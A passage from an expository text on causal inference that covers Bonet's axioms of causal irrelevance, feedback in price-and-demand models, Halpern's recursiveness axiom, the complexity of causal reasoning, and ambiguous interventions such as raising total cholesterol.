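Methods that reconstruct causal graphs from experiments need some assumption of this kind, but they differ in how much they assume. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* *(2024)* assumes that every path produces a change in distribution larger than a chosen threshold. According to *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* *(2023)*, Jin Tian and Pearl assumed in 2001 that intervening on a variable changes the distribution of everything downstream of it. Under this assumption, interventions show which variables are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct. For example, if X affects W and W affects Y, the same variables change whether or not there is also an arrow from X to Y. To find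 the full graph, Tian and Pearl needed a further assumption about direct effects.

The pill that prevents as many clots as it causes would violate either assumption. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proposes a weaker assumption because of such cancellations. It combines this with "intervention locality", the principle that an intervention can change only the variables it sets and those downstream of them. This principle follows from how structural models work.

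This principle corresponds to the reliable direction of the theorem about paths. Someone who knows the graph can use it to predict which experiments will show no effect. Inferring that there is no path because experiments showed no effect is much riskier, and in the rat trial I would trust that inference only if tumours were rare in every arm or the rats were genetically alike.

### Bonet's calculus

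Stability is unnecessary if we know that a variable makes no difference to any individual, as we might for a machine that we can reset and test repeatedly. The five axioms covered some of the inferences that are valid in that case, and Bonet set out to cover them all.

His calculus has nine axioms. One covers the truths of ordinary logic, and five are those listed above, with the weaker form of right decomposition. He added three:

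- **Weak transitivity:** (X ↛ YW | Z) and (W ↛ Y | ZX) ⇒ (X ↛ Y | ZW).
- **Linearity:** (X ↛ Y | ZV) and (X ↛ Y | ZU) and (U ↛ V | ZXW) and (V ↛ U | ZXW) ⇒ (X ↛ Y | ZW).
- **Context substitution:** (X ↛ YW | Z) and (X ↛ V | ZYW) and (W ↛ Y | ZX) ⇒ (X ↛ YV | Z).

We can use weak transitivity to identify the missing experiment in the food supplement case. We cannot declare the supplement harmless just because the supplement alone changes neither exercise nor tumours. But if exercise also makes no difference to tumours when we hold the supplement fixed, at either value, then the supplement makes no difference to tumours at any fixed level of exercise. The weaker form of right decomposition then gives (S ↛ C). In the example, this second experiment would have revealed the danger, because changing the exercise of rats on the supplement gives them tumours.

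Linearity covers a case with two mediators. Suppose diet makes no difference to tumours when we hold a rat's weight fixed, and none when we hold its insulin level fixed. Any influence of diet would then have to pass through both weight and insulin, one after the other. If neither weight nor insulin affects the other when diet is fixed, diet cannot influence tumours. Bonet proves this by applying composition repeatedly, without assuming that the model is stable.

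All nine axioms are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any model whose equations always have a unique solution. Completeness, meaning that we can derive every valid conclusion from the axioms, is harder to prove. Bonet proves it for two classes of models. In strong recursive models, which are what "recursive" usually means, one ordering of the variables works for all background states. In his wider class, the ordering can differ between background states. For instance, hunger might drive exercise in some rats, while exercise drives hunger in others.

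Bonet's proof constructs a model that satisfies any given consistent list of relevances and irrelevances. For each relevance on the list, he builds a small model in which that influence occurs and none that the list rules out does. He then combines the small models by giving each its own background state. The combined model satisfies the whole list because a variable is relevant if it makes a difference in at least one background state, and the irrelevances hold in every small model and so in every background state.

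But each completeness result relies on an extra rule of inference. For strong recursive models, the rule allows us to conclude anything that is true in every complete list of relevances and irrelevances that is compatible with what we know, obeys the nine axioms and has a graph without loops. For example, if we know that exercise influences diet, we can conclude that diet does not influence exercise. There are only finitely many such lists, so a computer could check them all in principle. The completeness result is less impressive than it sounds, because the axioms alone are not enough and the rule works by going through the possibilities. Bonet acknowledges that the rule seems "a little complex".

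Bonet also suggests using the calculus to decide which information to buy. An arrow is established if it appears in every graph compatible with what we already know. For each set of findings we could buy, we count how many more arrows it would establish, then choose the set with the lowest cost per new arrow. If one set establishes two arrows for £3,000 and another establishes one for £2,000, we should buy the first. This suits someone buying known results better than someone planning experiments, who cannot count the new arrows until the results are in. He does not claim that the calculation can be done efficiently.

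He left three questions open in 2001: whether the nine axioms are complete for all models with unique solutions, including those with feedback; whether any of the nine follows from the others; and which axioms could replace the special rules. All three still appear to be open.

Logicians have made more progress with richer languages, which can describe the values variables take under interventions and not only whether one variable is relevant to another. Halpern gives complete axioms in such a language for recursive models, models with unique solutions and arbitrary models. Barbero and Yang (2022), in *Characterizing counterfactuals and dependencies over causal and generalized causal teams*, give them for languages that combine counterfactuals with statements that one variable is a function of others. With finitely many values and background states, we could write each irrelevance as a list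 of equalities between potential responses and apply Halpern's axioms. But the list would need an entry for every combination of variables we might hold fixed, and, as in the search for backup genes, there are soon too many to write out.

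## Price and demand: influence in both directions

A rat's diet may affect how much it exercises, and its exercise may affect what it eats. Economics has the best-known example of such feedback: the price of a product affects how much of it people want, and how much they want affects the price. Galles and Pearl use a model with one equation for the quantity Q that households demand and one for the unit price P:

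- Q := b1 × P + d1 × I + U1
- P := b2 × Q + d2 × W + U2

I is household income, W is the wage rate for making the product, and U1 and U2 stand for everything else that affects demand and price. Q and P are the modelled variables, and the rest belong to the background state.

To try this with numbers, suppose that households would want 100 units if the product were free, and that each pound on the price lowers demand by one unit. Wages and other costs add £10 to the price, and each unit of demand adds 50p:

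- Q := 100 − P
- P := 10 + 0.5Q

We have to solve the two equations together. Substituting the second into the first gives Q = 90 − 0.5Q, so households buy 60 units at £40.

A law that fixes the price replaces the equation for P and leaves the equation for Q unchanged. Households want 70 units at a fixed price of £30 and 50 units at £50, so price influences demand. Rationing replaces the equation for Q instead. The price falls to £30 if households may buy only 40 units and to £35 if they may buy 50, so demand influences price.

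The causal graph has one arrow from P to Q and one from Q to P. Each intervention removes one of them, so the two experiments can separate influences that always act together in the undisturbed market.

The equations have exactly one solution unless b1 × b2 = 1. Here b1 × b2 = −0.5. Suppose instead that the good is a status symbol, which people want more of when it costs more, so that Q := 100 + 2P. Then b1 × b2 = 1, substitution gives Q = 120 + Q, and the model has no solution.

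### Three questions about a price

Galles and Pearl use the model to distinguish three questions about demand. Suppose tastes are the only background factor that changes from month to month, so that Q := 100 − P + U1, where U1 averages zero.

1. *What demand should we expect if a law fixes the price at £50?* The answer is 100 − 50 = 50 units on average.
2. *What demand should we expect if we read that the price is £50?* Nobody has interfered with the price, so its equation still holds and 50 = 10 + 0.5Q. Demand is therefore 80 units, and U1 must be 30.
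3. *The price is £50. What would demand have been at £40?* Tastes are as they are, so U1 stays at 30, and demand would have been 100 − 40 + 30 = 90 units.

In this market, months with high prices are also months with high demand, although raising the price lowers demand. Galles and Pearl add that we could learn something about demand from a reported price even if price had no effect on demand (b1 = 0), because demand would still affect the price.

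### Equilibrium and time

Real buyers and sellers take time to react. Galles and Pearl treat equations with feedback as a description of a system that has settled into equilibrium. Halpern, who also mentions wolves and rabbits as an example of feedback, shows how to include time in the model. He replaces each variable with a series of variables, one for each moment, and lets each depend only on earlier ones.

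Suppose the law fixing the price at £50 has just ended, and each month's price depends on the previous month's demand and each month's demand on the previous month's price. Over the next six months the price is £35, £35, £42.50, £42.50, £38.75 and £38.75, and it continues to approach £40. In this month-by-month model no variable influences an earlier one, so there is no feedback loop. The loop appears only when we merge all the months into one P and one Q.

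A system may never reach its equilibrium, even if its equations have only one solution. Halpern gives the equations X := Y and Y := −X, where both variables can be −1, 0 or 1. The only solution is 0 for both. But if both start at 1 and we update them step by step, the pair cycles forever through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The solution shows where the system could rest, but predicting what the system will do also requires knowing whether it gets there.

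Models with feedback need extra conditions to ensure exactly one solution (*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, 2026). Most theories of feedback cover only models that meet these conditions. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) extends the theory to models with several solutions, as long as each variable has finitely many values.

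### Using influence to rule out feedback

In a recursive model, no equation depends on a later variable. Halpern expresses the same requirement in terms of interventions, using his relation "affects": Y affects Z if, in some context, setting Y to some value changes Z compared with leaving Y alone. His recursiveness axiom says:

**If X0 affects X1, X1 affects X2, and so on up to Xk, then Xk does not affect X0.**

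The axiom holds in every recursive model because influence requires a directed path, which can only run from earlier variables to later ones. If a chain of influence leads from X0 to Xk, then Xk comes after X0 and cannot affect it.

Conversely, a model with unique solutions that obeys the axiom is recursive. Every arrow in the causal graph implies influence, so the arrows cannot form a ring. Some variable must then have no arrow into it, because otherwise we could follow the arrows backwards until we reached a variable we had already visited, which would complete a ring. We put this variable first, remove it from the graph, and repeat until all the variables are in order.

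Galles and Pearl had earlier given axioms for models in which the order of the variables is known, including a rule that setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. Halpern's axiom requires only that some order exists, so it suits an investigator who does not know the order.

When k is 1, the axiom rules out two variables affecting each other, and so rules out the market model. Mossé and colleagues give a probabilistic version of this case, in which if there is a positive chance that switching X would change Y, then there is no chance that switching Y would change X.

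### A ring of three

It is not enough to rule out mutual influence between pairs of variables. Halpern shows this with three variables that can each be 0, 1 or 2. His equations would fit three alarm boxes in a ring, where 0 means that a box is silent, 1 that it is sending a test signal, and 2 that its siren is on. Each box turns on its siren when the next box sends a test signal:

- X0 := 2 if X1 = 1, and 0 otherwise
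- X1 := 2 if X2 = 1, and 0 otherwise
- X2 := 2 if X0 = 1, and 0 otherwise

No equation ever gives the value 1, so all three boxes are silent unless somebody intervenes.

| What we set | X0 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X0 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X1 = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 = 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A test signal from X1 turns on X0's siren, but X2 ignores sirens, so X1 influences X0 but not X2. Similarly, X0 influences only X2, and X2 influences only X1. Holding the third box fixed does not let the influence go further, because that box is on the only path it could take.

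No pair of boxes has influence in both directions, so the model passes the test for pairs. But it is not recursive, because each box depends on another and none can come first. The same construction works with any number of boxes, so the axiom has to forbid rings of every length.

The example depends on the fact that influence can fail to carry through a chain, as with the crate and the warning lamp. If influence were always transitive, X1 would influence X2, because X1 influences X0 and X0 influences X2. Since X2 also influences X1, the two variables would influence each other, and a ban on such pairs would be enough to rule out the example.

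### Setting a variable or leaving it alone

Halpern compares setting Y with leaving it alone, while Galles and Pearl compare two settings of Y. The two comparisons detect the same influences if every set of equations has exactly one solution, because leaving Y alone then has the same effect as setting it to the value it would take anyway.

If the equations have several solutions, comparing two settings of X can give a different answer from comparing one setting with leaving X alone. Suppose the equations are X := Y and Y := X, where both variables can be 0 or 1. Setting X to 0 makes Y 0, and setting X to 1 makes Y 1, so Y differs between the two settings. If we leave X alone, both variables may be 0 or both may be 1. Halpern counts "Y is 0" as true only if Y is 0 in every solution, so neither "Y is 0" nor "Y is 1" is true, and there is no value to compare with. By his definition X does not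 affect Y, although anyone who can set X controls Y completely. This is not a problem in his paper, because he uses the relation only to describe recursive models, which always have unique solutions. For models with several solutions, it is better to compare two settings.

*From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) also compares setting a variable with leaving it alone, using Lewis's language of possible worlds. In a recursive structure, every earlier variable has the same value in the closest world where we set a later variable as in the closest world where we don't.

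### An auction and a shop

Two variables can influence each other even if no single background state has feedback. Bonet gives a model with two background states, which would fit two ways of selling fish. Let L be 1 if the price is low and Q be 1 if the quantity sold is large. At an auction, the boats have already landed a small catch, and the price depends on its size. In a shop, the owner has set a high price, and the quantity sold depends on the price.

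| | Equations | If we set Q to 1 | If we set L to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Q := 0, L := Q | the price becomes low | the quantity stays small |
| Shop | L := 0, Q := L | the price stays high | the quantity becomes large |

The quantity influences the price because it does so at the auction, and the price influences the quantity because it does so in the shop. The model therefore violates Halpern's axiom. But it is easy to solve in either state, starting with the quantity at the auction and with the price in the shop.

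The fish model therefore belongs to Bonet's wider class, in which each background state may have its own order, but it is not strong recursive. Bonet draws a causal graph for each state and combines them by including every arrow in any of them. The graphs for the auction and the shop have one arrow each, and the combined graph has a loop.

A loop in a causal graph is therefore weak evidence of feedback. Galles and Pearl illustrate feedback with a two-variable model whose equations have a unique solution, but their model has the same form as the fish model. X depends on Y in one background state, and Y depends on X in the other. To check whether a model has real feedback, we can apply Halpern's axiom to each background state separately.

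The fish model treats the type of market as given. If we add an equation for it, we may need to know the type of market to find the price, and the price to find the type of market. Suppose that a large catch makes the auction price low while the shop price stays high, and that a fisherman sells at the auction when the price is high and in the shop when it is low. The high shop price leads him to the auction, where the low price leads him back to the shop. The equations have no solution, although the price and the quantity have a clear order in each type of market.

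*Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) and *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) define two conditions that address this problem. The weaker one requires that the graph for each value of the context variable, here the type of market, has no loops. The stronger one also requires that no loop in the combined graph contains the context variable or anything upstream of it. Under the stronger condition, we can solve for the type of market first and then use the order for that type. Bonet's fish model is not strong recursive, but it meets the stronger condition if nothing in the model influences the type of market.

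*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in the retina. The type of a light-sensitive cone cell determines which kind of bipolar cell it connects to, and the connections a bipolar cell receives influence which kind it becomes. The paper avoids a loop by fixing an order for the nodes and generating the system one step at a time. As with the monthly prices, this separates events that the simpler model merges.

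### A loop that no order can replace

If we know only which variables influence which, we cannot tell the fish model from the market with real feedback. In both, price influences quantity and quantity influences price, and there is no third variable to hold fixed. With more variables we sometimes can. Bonet proves this with a four-variable model, which would fit a loan application:

- A, the amount somebody asks for, is given.
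- F, the clerk's file, has two entries, which copy A and M.
- M, the amount the manager approves, copies the first entry in F.
- N, the amount in the letter to the applicant, copies the second entry in F.

The file and the manager's decision, M, depend on each other, but the equations have only one solution, in which every variable equals the amount the applicant asked for. The amount asked for, A, influences the amount offered in the letter, N, because asking for more leads to a larger offer. If we hold M fixed, A no longer influences N.

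This could not happen if each background state had its own order. In such a state, F and M could not depend on each other, which leaves two possibilities:

- If M depends on F, it has no other way to affect the letter, so holding M fixed makes no difference to N.
- If F depends on M, then M does not respond to A. We can hold M at the value it already has, and changing A still changes N.

Either way, A would influence N even with M held fixed. Given the observed pattern of influence, F and M must therefore influence each other in at least one background state.

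The loop disappears if we split the file into two variables, one for each entry. The amount then passes in order from the application to the first entry, the manager, the second entry and the letter. So whether a model has feedback can depend on how finely it divides the world into variables.

### How hard causal reasoning is for a computer

Mossé and colleagues number the variables and call a model compatible with this ordering if no later variable influences an earlier one. They use this idea to study how hard causal reasoning is for a computer. The computer is given a list of statements about probabilities and must decide whether some model makes them all true. The same procedure can test whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, since it does if no model makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false.

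An investigator may assume that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that genes may affect smoking and cancer but not the tar. She adds survey data and asks whether smoking must raise the risk of cancer. In general, such problems could be very hard, because a complete description of one type of person would list the result of every possible intervention, and there are far too many. Mossé and colleagues show that only the interventions and variables mentioned in the problem's statements need to be considered. They also show that if any model makes the statements true, then so does some model that uses only a short list of such descriptions.

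A computer can quickly check whether a description fits an ordering. Suppose a description of one day with low pressure contains these results:

| Intervention | Pressure | Storm | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the needle to "low" | low | yes | "low" |
| Set the needle to "normal" | low | no | "normal" |

The description is impossible if the order is pressure, storm, needle, because the storm differs between the two rows even though the pressure is the same and nobody has set the storm. Something later in the order must have influenced it. The description is possible if the order is pressure, needle, storm. The algorithm makes this comparison for every variable and every pair of interventions that do not set that variable.

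Someone who is given the right order and the right short list can therefore turn the causal problem into a purely probabilistic one, by treating each description as an ordinary event that excludes the others. Mossé and colleagues use this to prove that adding interventions does not make the problems harder:

- If the statements only compare probabilities or sums of probabilities, the problem is NP-complete with or without interventions. Problems of this kind have solutions that are quick to check, but finding one may require a very long search.
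- If the statements contain conditional probabilities or products, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This, too, is the same with and without interventions.

Halpern proved in 2000 that the corresponding problem without probabilities is NP-complete for recursive models. He also showed that the computer can ignore variables the statement does not mention.

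The result of Mossé and colleagues depends on how we write the statements. Statisticians often add up probabilities over all combinations of several variables, and for 20 yes/no variables this sum has more than a million terms. A summation sign shortens the sum, but the languages that Mossé and colleagues study do not have one. Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* that adding a summation sign makes the problems much harder, because a short list of descriptions may no longer be enough.

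They then require the model to have a given causal graph. For statements about interventions that use only simple arithmetic, this raises the difficulty from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP also contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. This version seems closer to researchers' practice, since they usually use summation signs and often assume a graph.

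Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that deduction is the last stage of an investigation, after the hard work of finding reasonable assumptions. Someone studying smoking, for example, may find it much harder to justify the assumption about tar than to work out its consequences.

### Dependence in recent definitions

Recent work often defines causal graphs through a narrower relation than influence. In *Unintended Consequences*, X depends on Y if Y is a direct cause of X. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines dependence separately for each background state, but considers only models in which the same order of variables holds in every state.

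We can define the absence of feedback using either dependence or influence. A ring of dependences is also a ring of influences, because every direct cause is an influence. Each influence in a ring also requires a directed path, and these paths together contain a ring of arrows. In the ring of alarm boxes, the two relations are identical.

Authors also disagree about whether an arrow means that a dependence exists or only that it is allowed. *Unintended Consequences* draws an arrow exactly when there is a dependence. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026), a model consists of equations and a graph. Every dependence must have an arrow, but the graph may also contain extra arrows that the equations do not use. If there are no extra arrows, the paper calls the model exact.

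The difference matters for a product such as insulin, which patients need whatever it costs. Their demand might be Q := 100, while the price still depends on demand. An exact graph has one arrow, from demand to price. A graph of allowed influences may also have an arrow from price to demand, and a reader could mistake the resulting loop for feedback. In both kinds of graph, a missing arrow means there is no direct influence, but an arrow guarantees influence only in an exact graph.

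## Total cholesterol: interventions that are not well defined

When a law fixed the price in the market model, it did not matter how the law worked, because households reacted only to the price. For other variables, the outcome depends on how we make the change. The standard example is total blood cholesterol. Most of it travels in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL tend to have more heart disease, and people with more HDL tend to have less.

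Researchers once treated total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets intended to raise or lower the total. In some, a higher total led to more heart disease, and in others to less. We would expect such conflicts if some diets change mainly LDL and others mainly HDL.

### Raising the total by 20

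A toy model in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* makes the problem easy to calculate. Leaving out its random part, a patient's heart disease score R depends on LDL (L) and HDL (H) like this:

R := 2L − H

The total is T = L + H. This is a definition and not a structural equation, because L and H are parts of T and do not cause it.

Take a patient with L = 130 and H = 50, so that T = 180 and R = 210. There are many ways to raise the total to 200:

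| Change | L | H | Score R | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL rises by 20 | 150 | 50 | 250 | +40 |
| Both rise by 10 | 140 | 60 | 220 | +10 |
| HDL rises by 20 | 130 | 70 | 190 | −20 |
| LDL falls by 10, HDL rises by 30 | 120 | 80 | 160 | −50 |

If LDL rises by a and HDL by 20 − a, the score changes by 3a − 20. We can choose a to produce any change in the score, including none.

Observing patients is not enough to predict how raising total cholesterol will change the score. In the toy model, L and H vary independently and equally widely, so patients whose total is one unit higher have a score half a unit higher on average. A researcher who measured only T and R might therefore predict that raising the total by 20 adds 10 to the score. This is correct for a diet that raises LDL and HDL equally. But a diet that raises the total by 20 through LDL alone adds 40 to the score, and one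 that does so through HDL alone lowers the score.

The equation assumes that HDL protects the heart, which is now doubtful. Several drugs that raise HDL failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials, and people with genetic variants that raise it do not seem to have fewer heart attacks. One of the drugs, torcetrapib, also raised blood pressure, and more patients died taking it than taking the comparison treatment. Because it could affect the heart by a route that bypassed HDL, it did not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on HDL. The evidence that LDL harms the heart is much stronger. If HDL has no effect, the equation becomes R := 2L. Raising the total by 20 then adds 40 to the score if LDL rises and nothing if HDL does, so the effect still depends on how we raise the total.

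### Does the total influence heart disease?

The example comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, who call a manipulation ambiguous if specifying the value of a variable leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causing. In their version, each part is either high or low:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
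| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

If 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, about 48% of the population gets heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower this to 10% or raise it to 80%.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the question of what setting the total to medium would do. We could give both figures, weight them by how likely each way of setting the total is, say that we can't tell, or give only one figure. They call the last answer misleading, but it is the one a randomised trial gives. The trial would correctly measure the effect of the diet it used, and its data would not show that another diet with the same effect on the total might do the opposite.

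Ambiguity can also mislead researchers who infer causes from correlations. Suppose HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another, and researchers measure both diseases and the total, but not its parts. The diseases are independent of each other, but each is correlated with the total. If the total caused the first disease, anything correlated with the total should normally be correlated with that disease too, but the second disease is not. Researchers using the usual methods would therefore conclude that changing the total would have no effect on either disease. But raising the total by raising HDL increases the risk of the first disease from 20% to 90%. Once we allow for ambiguous manipulations, these methods can't determine whether changing the total would affect either disease.

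In Spirtes and Scheines's second set of risks, the risk of heart disease is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, however the total divides between HDL and LDL. The effect of the total on heart disease is then determinate, though its effect on the disease that HDL causes is still ambiguous. The faithfulness assumption would exclude this case, because both ways of reaching a medium total have to carry exactly the same risk. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the assumption to allow for it.

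A sensible test of whether a total has an effect of its own is whether every way of changing it by the same amount has the same result. This fits Woodward's reading of counterfactuals about interventions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" requires that Y be y under all such interventions, at least in the circumstances the model covers. Suppose Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. In Lewis's theory, "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because X is already between 1 and 3 and Y is 3. On Woodward's reading it is false, because other values of X in that range do not make Y 3. "The total is 200" resembles "X is between 1 and 3", since it covers many different settings of LDL and HDL. So there is no single score that our patient would have if we raised the total to 200.

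The general definition of influence is more permissive, because it requires an effect in only one context, and a context may hold other variables fixed. If we hold HDL fixed, then L = T − H and the equation becomes R := 2T − 3H, so each unit of the total adds two to the score. If we hold LDL fixed, it becomes R := 3L − T, so each unit subtracts one. Either way, the total influences heart disease.

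But this makes it very easy for a variable to count as an influence. For example, the sum of a patient's LDL and shoe size also influences heart disease, because raising the sum with shoe size held fixed raises LDL. Total cholesterol influences heart disease in this sense, but the claim is useless for advising patients unless we say which part of the total will change.

### Models with constraints

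Nobody can raise total cholesterol without raising at least one of its parts, so it would be a mistake to write T := L + H as a structural equation. An intervention on T would then replace that equation and leave L and H unchanged, so a patient could have a total of 200 with L = 130 and H = 50, which sum to 180. The total would also have no effect on the score, just as the barometer needle has no effect on the storm.

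Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, add a list of allowed combinations of values to the structural equations. They do this because an ordinary model lets us set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180 together, which is impossible. Their total also includes a third kind of particle, VLDL, but two are enough to show how the method works.

In the new kind of model, setting the total to 200 and doing nothing else has no solution, because LDL and HDL still follow their own equations and add up to 180. We also have to "disconnect" at least one part, which means deleting its equation so that the constraint determines its value:

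- If we disconnect LDL, HDL stays at 50 and LDL becomes 150. The score rises by 40.
- If we disconnect HDL, LDL stays at 130 and HDL becomes 70. The score falls by 20.
- If we disconnect both, any two values that add up to 200 are a solution. This is the ambiguous manipulation of Spirtes and Scheines.

Under Beckers and colleagues' rule for disconnection, a statement is true after we disconnect a variable if and only if it is true for every value to which we could set that variable. So if we disconnect both parts and set the total to 200, "the score goes up" and "the score goes down" are both false.

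Variables can be logically related without creating ambiguity. Suppose a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or above, and a model includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If it is 35°C and we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 without disconnecting the Celsius variable from its causes, the model has no solution. Every statement about the result is then vacuously true, including both that the patient gets heatstroke and that the patient doesn't. If we do disconnect the Celsius variable, it becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. Only one Celsius temperature corresponds to 104°F, so the two variables influence heatstroke equally.

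Positions in a plane are more like total cholesterol. We can move a point to a new horizontal coordinate by sliding it sideways, sliding it along the line through the origin, or rotating it around the origin. Each movement takes the point to a different place, and rotation works only if the new coordinate is smaller than the point's distance from the origin. We can represent each movement by disconnecting different coordinates.

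The method does not determine which part of the total to disconnect, and it shouldn't, because that depends on what a particular diet or drug does.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* considers another way to choose, which counts an action as a given intervention only if it is the simplest way of carrying it out. The paper's example is a game with three positions on the left, which pay +1, −1 and +1, and three on the right, which pay −1, +1 and −1. Players who pick a position at random win two thirds of the time if they end up on the left and one third if they end up on the right. Going left deliberately gives the same odds if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, the player always goes to the middle position and loses.

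The answer therefore depends on a measure of simplicity that has to come from outside the model, and no diet is obviously the simplest way to raise total cholesterol. Some epidemiologists are stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman among those who think that causal claims lack a clear meaning if we do not know what manipulating the cause would involve. Their paper is about whether obesity shortens life. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or taking up smoking, and we would not expect these to have the same effect on lifespan.

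### The moon and the tides

Woodward requires that an intervention on a cause be possible, but nobody can change the moon's gravity, which causes the tides. It may even be physically impossible to change it in a way that meets his conditions. Another massive body that came close enough to move the moon would also pull on the sea, and so affect the tides by a route that bypasses the moon.

Pearl's operation avoids the difficulty. We set the moon's gravity to a new value, without asking what could bring this about, and calculate the tides from Newton's theory. Woodward's entry contrasts such a "setting" intervention with a "possibility constrained" one, which has to be possible in some further sense. For Woodward, it is enough that well-grounded theories let us describe the change coherently and work out reliably what would follow, even if the change is physically impossible. Newton's theory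 lets us do this for the moon's gravity, which therefore counts as a cause of the tides. Woodward admits that this notion of possibility is not entirely clear.

Moving the moon is a better-defined intervention than raising total cholesterol. We know what moving the moon would mean, although nobody can do it. People can raise their total cholesterol by changing what they eat, but "raise the total by 20" does not specify a single change.

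Even a change in the moon's pull is somewhat ambiguous. According to the encyclopedia entry, we need not specify whether the moon's mass or its distance changes. That is true if we only want to know whether the tides would change, but the size of the effect depends on the method. The moon's pull weakens with the square of its distance, while the force that raises the tides weakens with the cube. If we doubled the pull by doubling the moon's mass, the tidal force would double, but if we did it by bringing the moon closer, the tidal force would become about 2.8 times as strong. The tides get stronger in both cases, whereas with cholesterol even the direction of the effect depends on the method.

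Asking what happens when we set a variable and asking whether we could possibly intervene on it give different answers in other cases too. Let X be 1 if an animal is a kitten and 0 if it is a lizard, and let Y be 1 if it is warm-blooded. If we write Y := X, then setting X changes Y, so being a kitten counts as a cause of warm-bloodedness. Woodward replies that we have no coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten. It would be clearer to look for genes and biochemical pathways, which we know how to manipulate. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin make a similar argument about race and gender. A researcher who sends employers identical applications under different names can change what they believe about an applicant's race, but that belief is a different variable from race itself.

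A conservation law connects the spins of two entangled particles. If we could simply set one spin to a different value, the law would give a different value for the other, so a setting intervention seems to make the relationship causal. But theorems in quantum physics are usually taken to mean that nobody can control one particle by intervening on the other. Woodward's stricter notion of intervention therefore lets us deny that the relationship is causal, as most physicists do.

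Pearl does not always rely on pure setting either. He writes that if we include the whole universe in a model, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to manipulate it. Yet we could still imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of physics to calculate what comes next, which is all a setting intervention requires.

Pearl's operation is enough within a given model, because the modeller has already decided which variables can be set. Woodward's requirement is more useful earlier, when we choose the variables. Someone who asks what would have to happen for total cholesterol to rise will soon notice several answers.

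### Which variables belong in the model?

Whether the total counts as a direct cause of the score also depends on which other variables we include:

| Variables besides R | Equation for R | Effect of raising T by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| T and H | R := 2T − 3H | +2 |
| T and L | R := 3L − T | −1 |
| T, L and H | R := 2L − H | T cannot change while L and H are fixed |

A variable is a direct cause of R only if changing it changes R while the other variables stay fixed. T qualifies in the first two rows. In the third row, none of T, L and H can change while the other two are fixed, so the score would have no direct causes. One remedy is to exclude sets of variables that we cannot fix independently of one another. The alternative is to follow Beckers and colleagues and let the total adjust whenever we change a part.

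Michael Strevens made a general objection of this kind in his 2007 review of *Making Things Happen*. Woodward defines contributing causes relative to a set of variables, so whether X causes Y seems to depend on which variables an investigator considers. In the contraceptive pill example, the pill is not a cause of thrombosis if the set contains only those two variables, but it becomes one when we add pregnancy.

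Woodward replied in 2008 that the definition concerns only whether a set *correctly represents* X as a contributing cause. X is a contributing cause, without qualification, if at least one set of variables represents it as one. The pill is therefore a cause of thrombosis, even if an investigator who leaves out pregnancy overlooks this.

The reply works only if adding variables never turns a cause into a non-cause. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, sets out Strevens's argument that it can. Adding variables can reveal that a supposed intervention on X affects Y by a route that doesn't go through X, which means it was not an intervention on X with respect to Y. If that supposed intervention was our only reason for calling X a cause of Y, X no longer counts as one.

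Strevens imagines a careless experimenter who wants to know whether bottled water causes heart disease and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food, which itself causes heart disease. According to Strevens, if we consider only salt, water and heart disease, salty food counts as an intervention on water, and water counts as a cause of heart disease. When we add the hardening of the arteries, we see that salt causes heart disease by a route that doesn't go through water.

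McCain answers that three variables are enough to discover this route. If we lock people in a room with a fixed amount of water and vary how much salty food they eat, their rate of heart disease will change. So salty food is not an intervention on water. This seems right, because we can tell that salt affects heart disease other than through water without knowing that it does so through the arteries.

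Strevens has a trickier version in which salty food leads some people to drink bottled water and others to drink red wine, which offsets the harm. Suppose 10% of people get heart disease without salty food. With it, half drink water and half drink wine, and 15% of the water drinkers get the disease but only 5% of the wine drinkers. Among the people whom salty food led to drink water, more water then goes with more disease, even though salty food makes no difference on average and so may seem to have no route of its own to the disease.

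McCain again suggests giving people only salty food and a fixed amount of water. This also removes the wine, which is not one of the three variables, so Strevens could object that McCain relies on facts from outside the set. McCain therefore adds an experiment in which wine is available but people have to drink so much water that they don't want the wine.

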